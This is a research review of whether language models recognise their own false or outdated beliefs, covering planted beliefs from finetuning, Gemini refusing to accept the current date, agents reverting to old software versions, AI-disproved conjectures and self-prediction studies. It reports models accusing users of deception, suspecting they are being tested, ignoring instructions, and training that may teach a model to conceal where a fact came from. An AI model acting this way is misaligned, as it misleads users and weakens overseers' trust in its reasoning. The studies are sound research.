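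The beliefs were weaker than those planted by ordinary document finetuning. The model abandoned them more often when a user objected, especially if they contradicted basic knowledge. They were also weaker for facts from outside sources, where the rate rose from about 16% after 100 training facts to about 60% after 4,000. In a larger, 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 90% of answers followed the tagged fact, but the model presented the fact as its own knowledge in no more than 20% and was openly following the prompt most of the time.

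To test more than the model's answers, Sutradhar and Roger translated its internal activations into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words were prominent when the tag contained a false fact. In the trained model, they were about as weak for false facts as for true ones. This fits with the trained model believing the false facts, but training could also have taught it to stop checking facts in the tag.

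A further training stage rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning where it came from. On some tests, this brought the model close to the results of ordinary document finetuning. But the reward also covered the model's written reasoning, so, as Sutradhar and Roger point out, the model may only have learned not to mention the tag. That would make the main test of belief much less informative.

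### How far planted beliefs resemble pretrained ones

Planted beliefs stand in for claims that a model absorbed over the whole of pretraining, but a claim planted afterward may behave differently. Knowing how a belief got there also doesn't make it easier to tell whether the model holds it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking a planted belief requires the same methods as checking any other belief, and leaves the same uncertainty about whether the model is playing a role.

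One known difference between planted beliefs and pretrained errors is prominence. Without precautions, models with planted beliefs brought them up in unrelated conversations. When Slocum and colleagues asked such models to identify something false that they had recently learned, some named the planted claim, but they named it at a similar rate when asked for something true. The models had detected that the topic was unusually prominent, but showed no sign of having judged the claim to be false. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each document with a special marker removed most of their ability to identify the planted claim. A pretrained error would probably be harder to find this way, because no burst of recent training makes it stand out.

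The planted documents were also all written to agree with one another, and when they described invented events from after the model's original training data ended, that data contained nothing to contradict them. By contrast, training data often includes criticism of real popular errors, so a model might more readily reject a common misconception than a planted claim about such an event. But a misconception may appear in varied text written over many more years, and variety made planted claims spread into other tasks.

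Later training erases edited facts more easily than pretrained ones. Like the evidence on variety, this suggests that pretrained errors may be more firmly established than inserted ones, at least when the inserted ones are edited facts. If 40,000 documents can produce a belief that survives debate and long reasoning, a more firmly established pretrained error could plausibly survive them too. Testing this would require tracking a real popular error through pretraining and counting both the documents that repeat it and those that criticize it.

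## Deployed systems: disbelieved dates and disproved conjectures

Deployed models often have a false belief about what year it is, even though nobody planted it. A model's training text stops at some date, but people use the model for months or years afterward. A model that knows how developers build and release models could infer that its sense of the present is out of date.

### A model that would not accept the year

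In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model would not accept that the year was 2025 (BusinessGhana, *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*). It repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was deliberately misleading it (The Hans India, *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*). Its training text ran only through 2024, and it initially had no internet access. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologized (Digital Watch, *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*).

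An earlier version had the same problem. In April 2025, a user reported on Google's developer forum, in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, that the model had blamed dates in 2025 on a faulty system clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologized for the error but then described April 3, 2025, as about a year away.

Gemini 3 often gave the right answer while its reasoning treated the present as fiction. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Kaufman (2026) asked it who led the US Department of War. It named the right person, but a summary of its reasoning shows that it had taken news pages from 2026 for satire or an alternate reality. When another prompt stated the current date, February 12, 2026, the model took this as further evidence that someone was testing it with an invented scenario. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case, in which a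 writer asked Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events and its reasoning treated the piece as fiction set in 2025.

Gemini should have doubted its own sense of the date rather than its evidence. Its suspicion of a test wasn't absurd, though, since models go through many artificial tasks in training and researchers do give them invented documents.

### Why a deployed model should expect a later date

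Suppose a model's training text ends in December 2024, the developer releases it 11 months later, and people use it for a year. Nearly all of its conversations with users will take place between November 2025 and November 2026. Without other evidence, its best guess at the date is about May 2026, and 2024 is one of the least likely years.

The model may also underestimate how recent its training data is. People keep writing about an event for years, so the last few months before the cutoff are covered more thinly than they eventually will be. Both errors make the model's guess at the date too early, so it should guess later. These errors are easier to correct than most in a pretraining prior, because their direction is certain and their rough size is public knowledge.

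How a model should interpret evidence about the date depends on its prior. Suppose a user shows it a news article dated November 2025. Such an article is easy to find if the date is real, but if it is still 2024, perhaps one user in a hundred would forge one, so the likelihood ratio is 100. A model that gives 2025 a probability of 1 in 10,000 should raise this to about 1 in 100 and conclude that the article is probably a forgery. A model that takes its own release into account and starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favor of a later date should end at 1,900 to 1. Gemini may therefore have reasoned correctly from a very bad prior when it made its accusations against Karpathy.

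### Where the disbelief comes from

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, measured this disbelief across many documents. For Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, the team used 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. An automatic grader counted the responses that expressed skepticism, in the reasoning or the answer, that it was really 2026. (SFT is supervised finetuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example replies.)

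The team then finetuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, a model that does not show this disbelief. They varied only which model had written the replies. The finetuned model doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them. The disbelief did not persist when the replies were the ones Olmo 3 had originally learned from, or when they came from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

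All of these versions had the same pretraining text, so an outdated prior can't be the whole explanation. Pretraining leaves the model without recent knowledge, but the example replies strongly affect whether it disputes a document's date.

At least one of the two competing replies mentioned a date for 734 of the 10,000 prompts. Using Gemini's replies for just those prompts was enough to produce the disbelief, and using Olmo's was enough to prevent it. But deleting the 734 prompts made almost no difference. The team suggests that the disbelief fits the rest of Gemini's replies well enough for the model to pick it up without seeing direct examples. Adding good examples therefore appears to be a better way to remove the habit than deleting bad ones.

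Later training may not remove this disbelief either. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* found that versions of Gemini with only pretraining and supervised finetuning scored much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. The problem isn't limited to Gemini. A commenter on Google DeepMind's disbelief study ran a quick test on Google's open Gemma models and found that they also doubted the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did.

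### What newer models do

Some newer models behave better partly because their developers tell them how to in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The prompt in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model the current date and says that its reliable knowledge ends in May 2026. It tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today, and to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check.

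The same prompt describes how Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026 and instructs Claude not to deny it. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found the same instruction about dates in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, with the cutoff moved to June. A model that handles dates well under these instructions is discounting its prior because the prompt tells it to, so its performance is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

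Without such help, the date a model gives for today roughly follows the end of its knowledge. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about what happened on particular days and found where their accuracy fell off. That point correlated fairly well with the date the models gave for today. He left out recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's interface inserts the real date into every request. The correlation doesn't settle whether models allow for the delay before release, since a model that always added eight months would produce an equally good one.

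Shankar also found that Claude Opus 5 seemed to have no knowledge beyond that of earlier models with a January 2026 cutoff. If he is right, its system prompt overstates how recent its knowledge is by about four months, and a model that relied on the prompt would be overconfident about those months.

The best evidence that models can make the inference themselves comes from *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026), in which Variengien let leading models search the web and run code to learn about themselves. Their views of themselves changed very little, and most of the change came from finding their training cutoff and concluding that they must have been released after it. This reasoning about dates is correct, but the models had been asked to investigate themselves, which is a strong hint. Variengien also describes these as quick experimental results.

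### The year a model names and the year its verbs imply

A model can name the right year and still write as if it were a different year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) measured these two behaviors separately.

The researchers find the year a model names by asking it in ten ways, for instance by requesting a story that opens with the current year, and averaging the answers. They also infer a year from the model's verb tenses, without asking for the date. They give the model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and compare the probability of "was" or "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" or "will". For 1960, the past forms should be much more likely. They repeat this for later years, and the inferred year is the first in which the present and future forms are together more likely than the past forms.

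For 13 base models, the year implied by their verbs missed the end of the training text by an average of only 0.85 years, even though the models learned mostly from older text. In OLMo 2's two stages of pretraining, the years mentioned most often were 2008 and 2010, while the text ran to 2023. The verbs therefore reflected how writers use tense, not just which years they mention most.

The year the model names comes mainly from finetuning. Before finetuning, OLMo 2 gave inconsistent answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on the version. Afterward, it named 2023 every time. When the researchers removed every training example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, the finetuned model still answered consistently, but with 2021.

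They then tried to change both years in a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights. One method was to finetune the model on examples with a dated prompt, then state a target year in the system prompt. Another was to finetune it on data in which they shifted every four-digit number by the same amount. The table shows the results for eight targets.

| Target year | Stated in prompt: named | Stated in prompt: implied | Shifted finetuning: named | Shifted finetuning: implied |
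|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 | 1988 | 2020 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 | 2041 | 2040 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 | 2058 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 | 2223 | 2022 |

When the prompt stated the year, the named year was correct for 94.6% of the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, and the implied year was correct for 1.7% (six years). The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 targets.

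The 1.7% makes the failure look somewhat worse than it would be in practice, because the targets include years like 1900 and 2223, and a realistic deployment date is a few years after the training text ends. The prompt worked for 2029, the only such date in the table, but that may be partly luck, since the same model implied 2024 when the prompt said 2041. Results for other models varied a great deal. Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 27 billion weights both named the stated year every time, but the implied year matched it in 1.1% and 53.3% of cases, respectively. No other model the team tested reached 40%.

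After finetuning, the implied year matched the target exactly in only one of the eight models, but it came within a year for 2041 and within eight years for 2058. Finetuning failed completely for the dates before 2017 and for the distant future. Direct edits to the weights separated the named year from the implied year more cleanly than finetuning did. Editing the statement "The current year is" made the named year match all eight targets and left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. Editing the link between years and verb tenses brought the implied year within six years of every target and left the named year at 2022 or 2023.

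A correction is only verbal if the model can state the new information but its other behavior still reflects the old. A person who knows it is January may harmlessly keep writing last year's date on forms. It would matter more if the old date affected how a model judged whether a drug was still new or a law still in force. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test such judgments, and verb tense is a narrow sample of behavior. Their models are also much smaller than Gemini 3. But the split resembles what Kaufman saw, where the model accepted 2026 in its answer but not in its reasoning.

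### Agents that return to old software

Knowledge of software becomes outdated faster than most other knowledge, and text about an old version stays online after a new one appears. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, saw the effect of this when they tried to have AI agents write four machine learning papers with little human help. Three attempts failed, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the fourth paper. Claude Code wrote and ran the code, using the 2025 models Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.

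The agent kept using an outdated command to share files with Modal, a cloud computing service, although its instructions and the current documentation gave the new one. When told to search for the latest version of a software library, it installed a version from its training data without searching. It also ignored a dataset's column names and loaded the more common "Prompt" and "Response". Trehan and Chopra list this bias among the main problems in three of the four attempts.

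Supplying the documentation later, when the agent was about to write the code, helped only until something went wrong. The agent then often blamed the libraries and went back to the versions from its training text, insisting that they were correct. An error message may not identify what is wrong with the program, so the agent could use it to justify restoring what it already expected, much as Gemini treated the date in its prompt as evidence that it was being tested.

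Forgetting could explain some of this. Trehan and Chopra also report that the agents lost track of earlier decisions during long tasks, and an agent that has forgotten an instruction will fall back on its defaults without weighing the instruction against them. They give examples but no rates, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

Forgetting is a less likely explanation in a smaller case, because the task was so short. A developer used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to remove filler words from speech transcripts. According to the developer's forum post, *gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints*, the model changed "Claude Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5" and "Opus 4" to "Opus 3". Replacing an unfamiliar name with a familiar one is often right in a transcript, since speech recognition often gets names wrong, but it introduces an error when the name is correct and unfamiliar only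 because it is new.

### Conjectures that experts believed

AI systems have disproved mathematical conjectures that experts thought were likely true. A conjecture is an unproved claim, but many mathematicians may believe it, and their writing, which models are trained on, should reflect the common view.

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three square grid with unit spacing give 12 such pairs. With larger grids and a well-chosen spacing, Erdős could get about

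n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls slowly toward 1 as n grows, so the number of pairs rises only slightly faster than the number of points. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

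The second case concerns multiplication. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, which is a trillion for million-digit numbers. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster method and conjectured that the best possible one would need about n log n steps, or roughly 20 million in this example, ignoring constant factors. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that achieves this in 2019. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer steps. That month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the algorithm in *The Mathocalypse*, and Harvey confirmed in a note on it that experts had widely believed n log n to be the limit.

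These results rule out the strongest pessimistic view, that a model trained on experts' writing can't get beyond what those experts expect.

### Doubt about the text, or a search with a check

A model can refute a conjecture without first doubting the people who believed it. Suppose it considers a conjecture 95% likely to be true and so devotes 95 of its 100 attempts to proving it and five to refuting it. If the conjecture is false, all 95 attempts at a proof must fail. But if each attempt at a refutation has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of the five works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A successful attempt gives the model a valid refutation even though it never lowered its 95% estimate beforehand.

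A valid refutation also outweighs any prior short of complete certainty, because a true conjecture can't have one. A model that accepts a refutation it produced itself is yielding to evidence, which is the first and least demanding of the four abilities. The mathematical literature helps too, because it labels conjectures as unproved, while popular errors usually come with no such label. A model that tries to refute a conjecture is therefore following its training text.

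Doubt about the conjecture could still have helped the model disprove it. A model that recognized how little evidence supported a common belief would spend more effort trying to refute it, and would succeed sooner. Researchers can't test this from the finished proof alone, because it doesn't include the probability the model gave the conjecture before it began or a record of how it divided its effort.

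Some evidence suggests that models learn a biased view of which methods work. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro on Erdős problems, observed that models are often "overly confident in the power of existing methods" (quoted in Trehan and Chopra). They find this unsurprising because published mathematics seldom explains why an obvious approach fails. Unpublished drug trials leave the same gap in medicine. Later models have solved much harder problems, but they could have done so by trying more approaches, without getting better at judging which ones were likely to fail.

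Differences in how claims can be checked may explain why language models disproved an 80-year-old conjecture but struggled to accept the current date. Anyone can verify a proof step by step without trusting its author. A news article dated 2026 persuades only a reader who already thinks it could be 2026. Karpathy's Gemini accepted the date after running its own search, but Kaufman's had search results and still called them simulated. Most widely held errors are more like the date than the conjecture in this respect. For example, no short proof shows how well an antidepressant works, and a search returns many of the same journal articles that the model trained on.

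### How far selected cases can be trusted

Karpathy's conversation shows that a leading model could explain away strong evidence about the date, but not how often this happened. People share conversations like this because they are funny, and they rarely post ones in which a model accepts the year. Kaufman's examples are a little more informative because he thought of ordinary questions and looked at the reasoning behind each answer, but he was writing about a problem he had already noticed. The 800 prompts from Google DeepMind are better evidence of how common the disbelief is, at least for documents of that kind.

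The mathematical examples have the opposite selection bias, toward successes. On the day it published the multiplication algorithm, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. That is remarkable as mathematics, but it doesn't measure how well the model judges which beliefs are suspect. To measure that, researchers would also need to count the false conjectures it kept trying to prove and the true ones it wasted effort trying to refute.

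## Self-reports: whether models know which of their beliefs are suspect

The most direct way to find out which of its beliefs a model treats as unreliable is to ask it. Any current assistant will report that its training data contains biases, but the third ability requires it to correctly identify the particular beliefs that its training text has distorted.

### Why a general admission is no evidence

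People have often written that language models learn from biased text, so a model will repeat this whether or not it can identify any of its own biased beliefs. The statement is therefore almost no evidence that the model can identify them.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, notes that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to say so, without examining anything inside itself. Lindsey calls such a report accurate but ungrounded. A grounded report would change if the thing it describes changed. A model would probably still call its training text biased if developers removed every bias from that text but left in what people say about language models.

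A list of specific beliefs is better evidence because researchers can check it. Suppose they examine 200 claims that a model asserts and find 40 that are repeated in text far more often than the evidence warrants. If the model names 20 of these claims as suspect, guessing would get about four right, so getting 15 right would show that it can pick out suspect claims. This might not be self-knowledge, though. The model's training text could have included descriptions of popular errors, and a different model might produce nearly the same list.

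Researchers do not appear to have published any test of whether a model can accurately list its own suspect beliefs. The closest evidence comes from research on whether models can predict their own behavior.

### Predicting one's own behavior

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested twelve model entries from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning. The nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy, choosing answers for points, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, blackmail and similar misconduct, and two kinds of behavior by an airline's customer service agent.

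In Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy evaluation, a model answers 20 questions in each of many academic subjects, and a simulated user insists that a different answer is right. They record how often the model abandons a correct answer in each subject. They also ask the model to predict these rates, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, as Llama 3.3 did by predicting that it would never give in.

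The table shows the average correlations over all the evaluations.

| What the model sees | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The models seem to have predicted their own rates from what they know about AI assistants in general, so the score of 0.24 is not good evidence of self-knowledge. If assistants in general give in more often on law than on arithmetic, a model that knows this can predict its own rates fairly well without knowing anything about itself. The middle column shows the score when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, and it was no lower.

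Other comparisons gave similar results. The models' answers matched their own behavior (0.27) hardly better than other models' behavior (0.25). When Blandfort and Pawar showed each model its own measured record, its predictions of its remaining rates scored 0.19, while those of a fixed outside model with the same record scored 0.28. Predictions made by averaging the other models' measured behavior scored 0.53.

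Self-knowledge can only help where models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of behavior that is specific to one model as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between that model's behavior and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 4% for factual knowledge, so failure there means little. It reached about 97% in the airline evaluations, where there was much more to know, although each of those correlations rests on only seven conditions. After they accounted for the other models' behavior, seeing the exact items still gave a small advantage of 0.12. Some of that may be self-knowledge, or just a better reading of the items.

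Naming the model clearly lowered its predicted rates of harmful behavior, by about 15 percentage points compared with when the same description referred to AI agents in general. The leading models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest advantage.

These results concern behavior, and beliefs from pretraining may differ because labs train on much of the same public text, so their models probably share many popular errors. A model could use general knowledge of which claims that text overstates to make a useful list of suspect beliefs, without any special access to itself. But it could not determine from that knowledge alone which of those claims it still believes. Assistants have learned to reject many famous myths, and a list of such myths would miss the errors that nobody has written about.

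### Training a model on its own record

Finetuning can improve some self-predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues finetuned a model to predict its own behavior. The model's predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behavior, which suggests that the first model had information the records did not contain.

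Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with 30,000 examples. Llama's accuracy at predicting a property of its next response, such as the second word, rose from 45.8% to 73.6% on new categories of prompt. But its self-reports about general tendencies barely improved, with an average correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after. Their untested explanation is that the model's activations already partly represent the next response when it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect a report to that representation. General tendencies would be harder to report because no single calculation represents a rate across hundreds of prompts.

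Training directly on rates worked better. Blandfort and Pawar measured how the wording of yes-or-no questions affected each model's agreement, then trained the model to predict its own rates. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation on new categories rose from −0.17 to about 0.7, but there was no consistent gain on sycophancy or factual knowledge. The training also changed the behavior the model was learning to predict, so a finetuned model partly described its behavior before training. Training a model this way to list its suspect beliefs might likewise change which beliefs are suspect.

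### Estimating how common something is

A model could find suspect claims by comparing how often they are repeated in text with how good the evidence for them is. To do this, it would need at least a rough estimate of how often they appear.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked such estimates against a real corpus. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3, then asked two versions of the model how popular each one was. Ratings on a scale of 0 to 1,000 had an average rank correlation with the counts of 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger. When the models were asked which of two names was more popular, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.80.

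These figures overstate how finely the models can judge frequency. Mozafari and colleagues used only the 200 rarest and 200 most common of 5,000 names in each category. A model that could tell the two groups apart, but ordered the names within them at random, would score about 0.75. The average correlations were between 0.24 and 0.31 within the rare group and between 0.30 and 0.51 within the common group. The models can therefore roughly separate common names from rare ones, but are much less accurate at ranking names within each group.

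The prompts also asked about popularity, not about the training text. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia page views. But every correlation they report is with the training text, so none of them shows how closely the judgments follow page views. The study also doesn't cover claims, which they leave for future work.

Models may have much less evidence to use when judging single sentences. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared how well two families of models with public training text predicted sentences that appeared more often in one family's training text. Repetition had no measurable effect between 1 and 1,000 copies. A model probably can't use how easily it predicts a sentence to distinguish five copies in its training text from five hundred. It might still register a claim that appears in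 many different wordings.

van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, connected estimates of frequency with judgments of truth. They took false statements about the climate that each of three models had correctly labeled false, and reworded them to sound uncertain, for instance by adding "it is believed that". The models stopped calling about 25% of them false, and about half of those worded as beliefs. The researchers also asked how frequently people make each kind of statement, on a scale of 1 to 100. A rating ten points higher went with odds of escaping the label "false" that were 2.0 times as high for GPT-4o, 1.6 times for DeepSeek-V2 and 1.3 times for Llama 3.

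This could be a frequency bias, in which models treat common statements as truer. But "it is believed that the climate isn't changing" is a statement about what people believe, and the more people say it, the truer it is. Nobody checked the ratings against a corpus, and for two of the three models the ratings explained very little of the variation. Van de Sande and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

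### Measuring a prior from outside

The method of Cheng and colleagues, which separates a model's prior from the evidence in the prompt, doesn't require the model's opinion of itself. If yᵢ is the log-ratio of the probabilities of two answers to prompt i, and δᵢ is the evidence that the prompt supplies, their best estimate of the prior's log-ratio works out as

û = Σ(yᵢ − δᵢ) / (m + λ),

where m is the number of prompts and λ is a constant that pulls the estimate slightly toward zero. When the prompts contain no evidence, δᵢ is zero and û is nearly the average of the observed log-ratios.

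Besides their cipher experiment, Cheng and colleagues applied this to questions about social groups where the right answer is that nobody can tell, like the one about the grandfather and the phone. The usual bias score for such questions can hide how often a model answers "unknown". One model might pick the stereotyped answer 60% of the time and the opposite one 40%. Another might answer "unknown" 80% of the time and pick the stereotyped answer the other 20%. The gap between stereotyped and opposite answers is 20 points for both, but the first model never gives the right answer.

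They found a case like this in a version of Gemma 3, which had similar bias scores for disability and religion. On disability questions, it seldom chose "unknown" and gave substantial probability to both other answers. On religion questions, it mostly chose "unknown", and the rest leaned toward the stereotype.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) used a different outside method. For a coin, the model would see some flips and guess the rate of heads, a program would generate new flips from that guess, and the model would guess again from the new flips alone. After enough rounds, the original flips no longer matter, and the guesses are distributed like the model's prior. This holds only if the model guesses as a Bayesian reasoner would, which experiments by Falck and colleagues give some reason to doubt. The priors Zhu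 and Griffiths obtained from GPT-4 broadly resembled people's priors.

Neither study asked the models to describe their priors. *AutoElicit* (2024) compared the priors GPT-3.5 stated with those implied by its predictions. It asked the model how strongly facts about a patient, such as waking at night, should predict an illness. It also had the model make predictions and worked out which weights would reproduce them. The two sets of priors differed on all five medical datasets. The inferred weights were often close to zero, so the researchers suspect that the model stated its knowledge well but failed to use it. A model could likewise list its suspect beliefs correctly and then fail to use that list when making predictions.

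Newer models seem more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that stated probabilities are a useful guide to the direction of a model's beliefs, and that more capable models act more closely in line with the exact probabilities they state. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a strict test of this consistency. If a stated probability reflects all of the model's information about a claim, then among the claims it rates at 70%, its choices should not help predict which are true.

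Outside tests can also find biases that a model doesn't mention. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automatically varied details in applications for jobs, loans and university places in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. In seven models, they found details, including Spanish fluency and formal writing, that changed decisions but that the models didn't cite as grounds in their written reasoning.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings of another model's behavior agreed with that model's self-report, but human ratings of the same behavior did not. A researcher who used one model to check another's list of suspect beliefs could get the same false confirmation.

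Even a perfect measurement of a prior does not show that it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues could call their models biased because they knew that the prompts favored no answer. To call a model biased about antidepressants, someone would also have to work out what the evidence supports.

### A fluent diagnosis

A small study shows that a model can explain a bias articulately and still judge poorly. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and hedged. After most sessions, Lee revealed who wrote each answer and asked the model to explain its choices. The first two columns of figures below come from sessions with no added context, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

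| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes most often, and was the least accurate and most confident. Having more mistakes to explain doesn't seem to account for the mentions, because GPT-4o was wrong about as often and almost never mentioned stereotypes. The difference looks more like a habit of phrasing than a sign of how each model reached its answers.

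The study can't show how common the problem is, because it has only three texts, on one topic and in one language, and Lee chose them for their misleading style. The last column counts words beginning with "stereotyp" without separating self-criticism from other uses. Also, once the ages are known, anyone can see that a stereotype would have led to the wrong match.

A hint can have a similar effect. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT produced stereotyped word associations and identified them as biased only after the user asked whether it could be wrong. Stereotyping is among the most widely discussed faults of language models, so this example gives little evidence about whether models can recognize errors that fewer people have described.

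### What models do know about themselves

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large models could often judge whether their answers were right, and could partly predict which questions they could answer. This ability helps catch guesses about obscure subjects, but popular errors are harder to catch.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of wrong answer. A model may correctly answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama studied, and wrongly give the same answer when asked where he was born. Both answers come from a strong association between the two names. When a model instead invents a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about, its internal activity looks different from its activity in the Obama examples.

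The researchers tested Llama 3 and Mistral on 12,293 factual questions. They sorted the wrong answers by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the prediction changed. In Llama, detectors that read internal signals could tell a correct answer from a wrong one 86% to 93% of the time when the wrong answer had little to do with the name. When the wrong answer came from a strong association with the name, they succeeded 48% to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. A model trained to decline to answer did so for 82% of the first kind of error and 33% of the second.

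Errors from association were also more common for famous subjects. They made up 1% of Llama's answers about the subjects least viewed on Wikipedia and 14% of its answers about the most viewed, where another 52% were correct. If a model withheld every answer that lacked a strong association, 66 of every 100 answers about the most viewed subjects would remain, and 14 of those (21%) would still be wrong. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject's name makes some similarity to correct answers inevitable, but other measurements of the network also showed this similarity. The internal signal seems to indicate that the model is recalling something, whether or not it is true.

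*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with the same limit. It taught a small Qwen model about fictional events and separately trained it, on ordinary trivia, to report whether it knew an answer. The model's reports then partly distinguished the fictional facts it had learned from those it hadn't, although it had never practiced reporting on either. Since the events never happened, the model was reporting what its training contained, and it would do the same for a popular error.

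The strongest evidence that models can examine their own states comes from Lindsey's experiments with Claude models. To get a pattern that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activations on an ordinary prompt. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before the pattern had affected any text it could have read for clues.

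With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. They almost never reported an injection when there was none, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which also describes replications in open models. One replication found that some, but not all, of the effect might come from the model noticing that the text looks unusual given its altered state. Results also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a Llama model a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a Qwen model improved.

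The models Lindsey tested detected a pattern that did not belong in the conversation. But a popular error is part of a model's normal answers, so there may be nothing out of place to detect.

In more ordinary tests, models show less sign of privileged access, which is information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), a model's stated judgments about language matched its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could work out how much randomness its developers' software was adding to its word choices, but another model could do so equally well from the same text.

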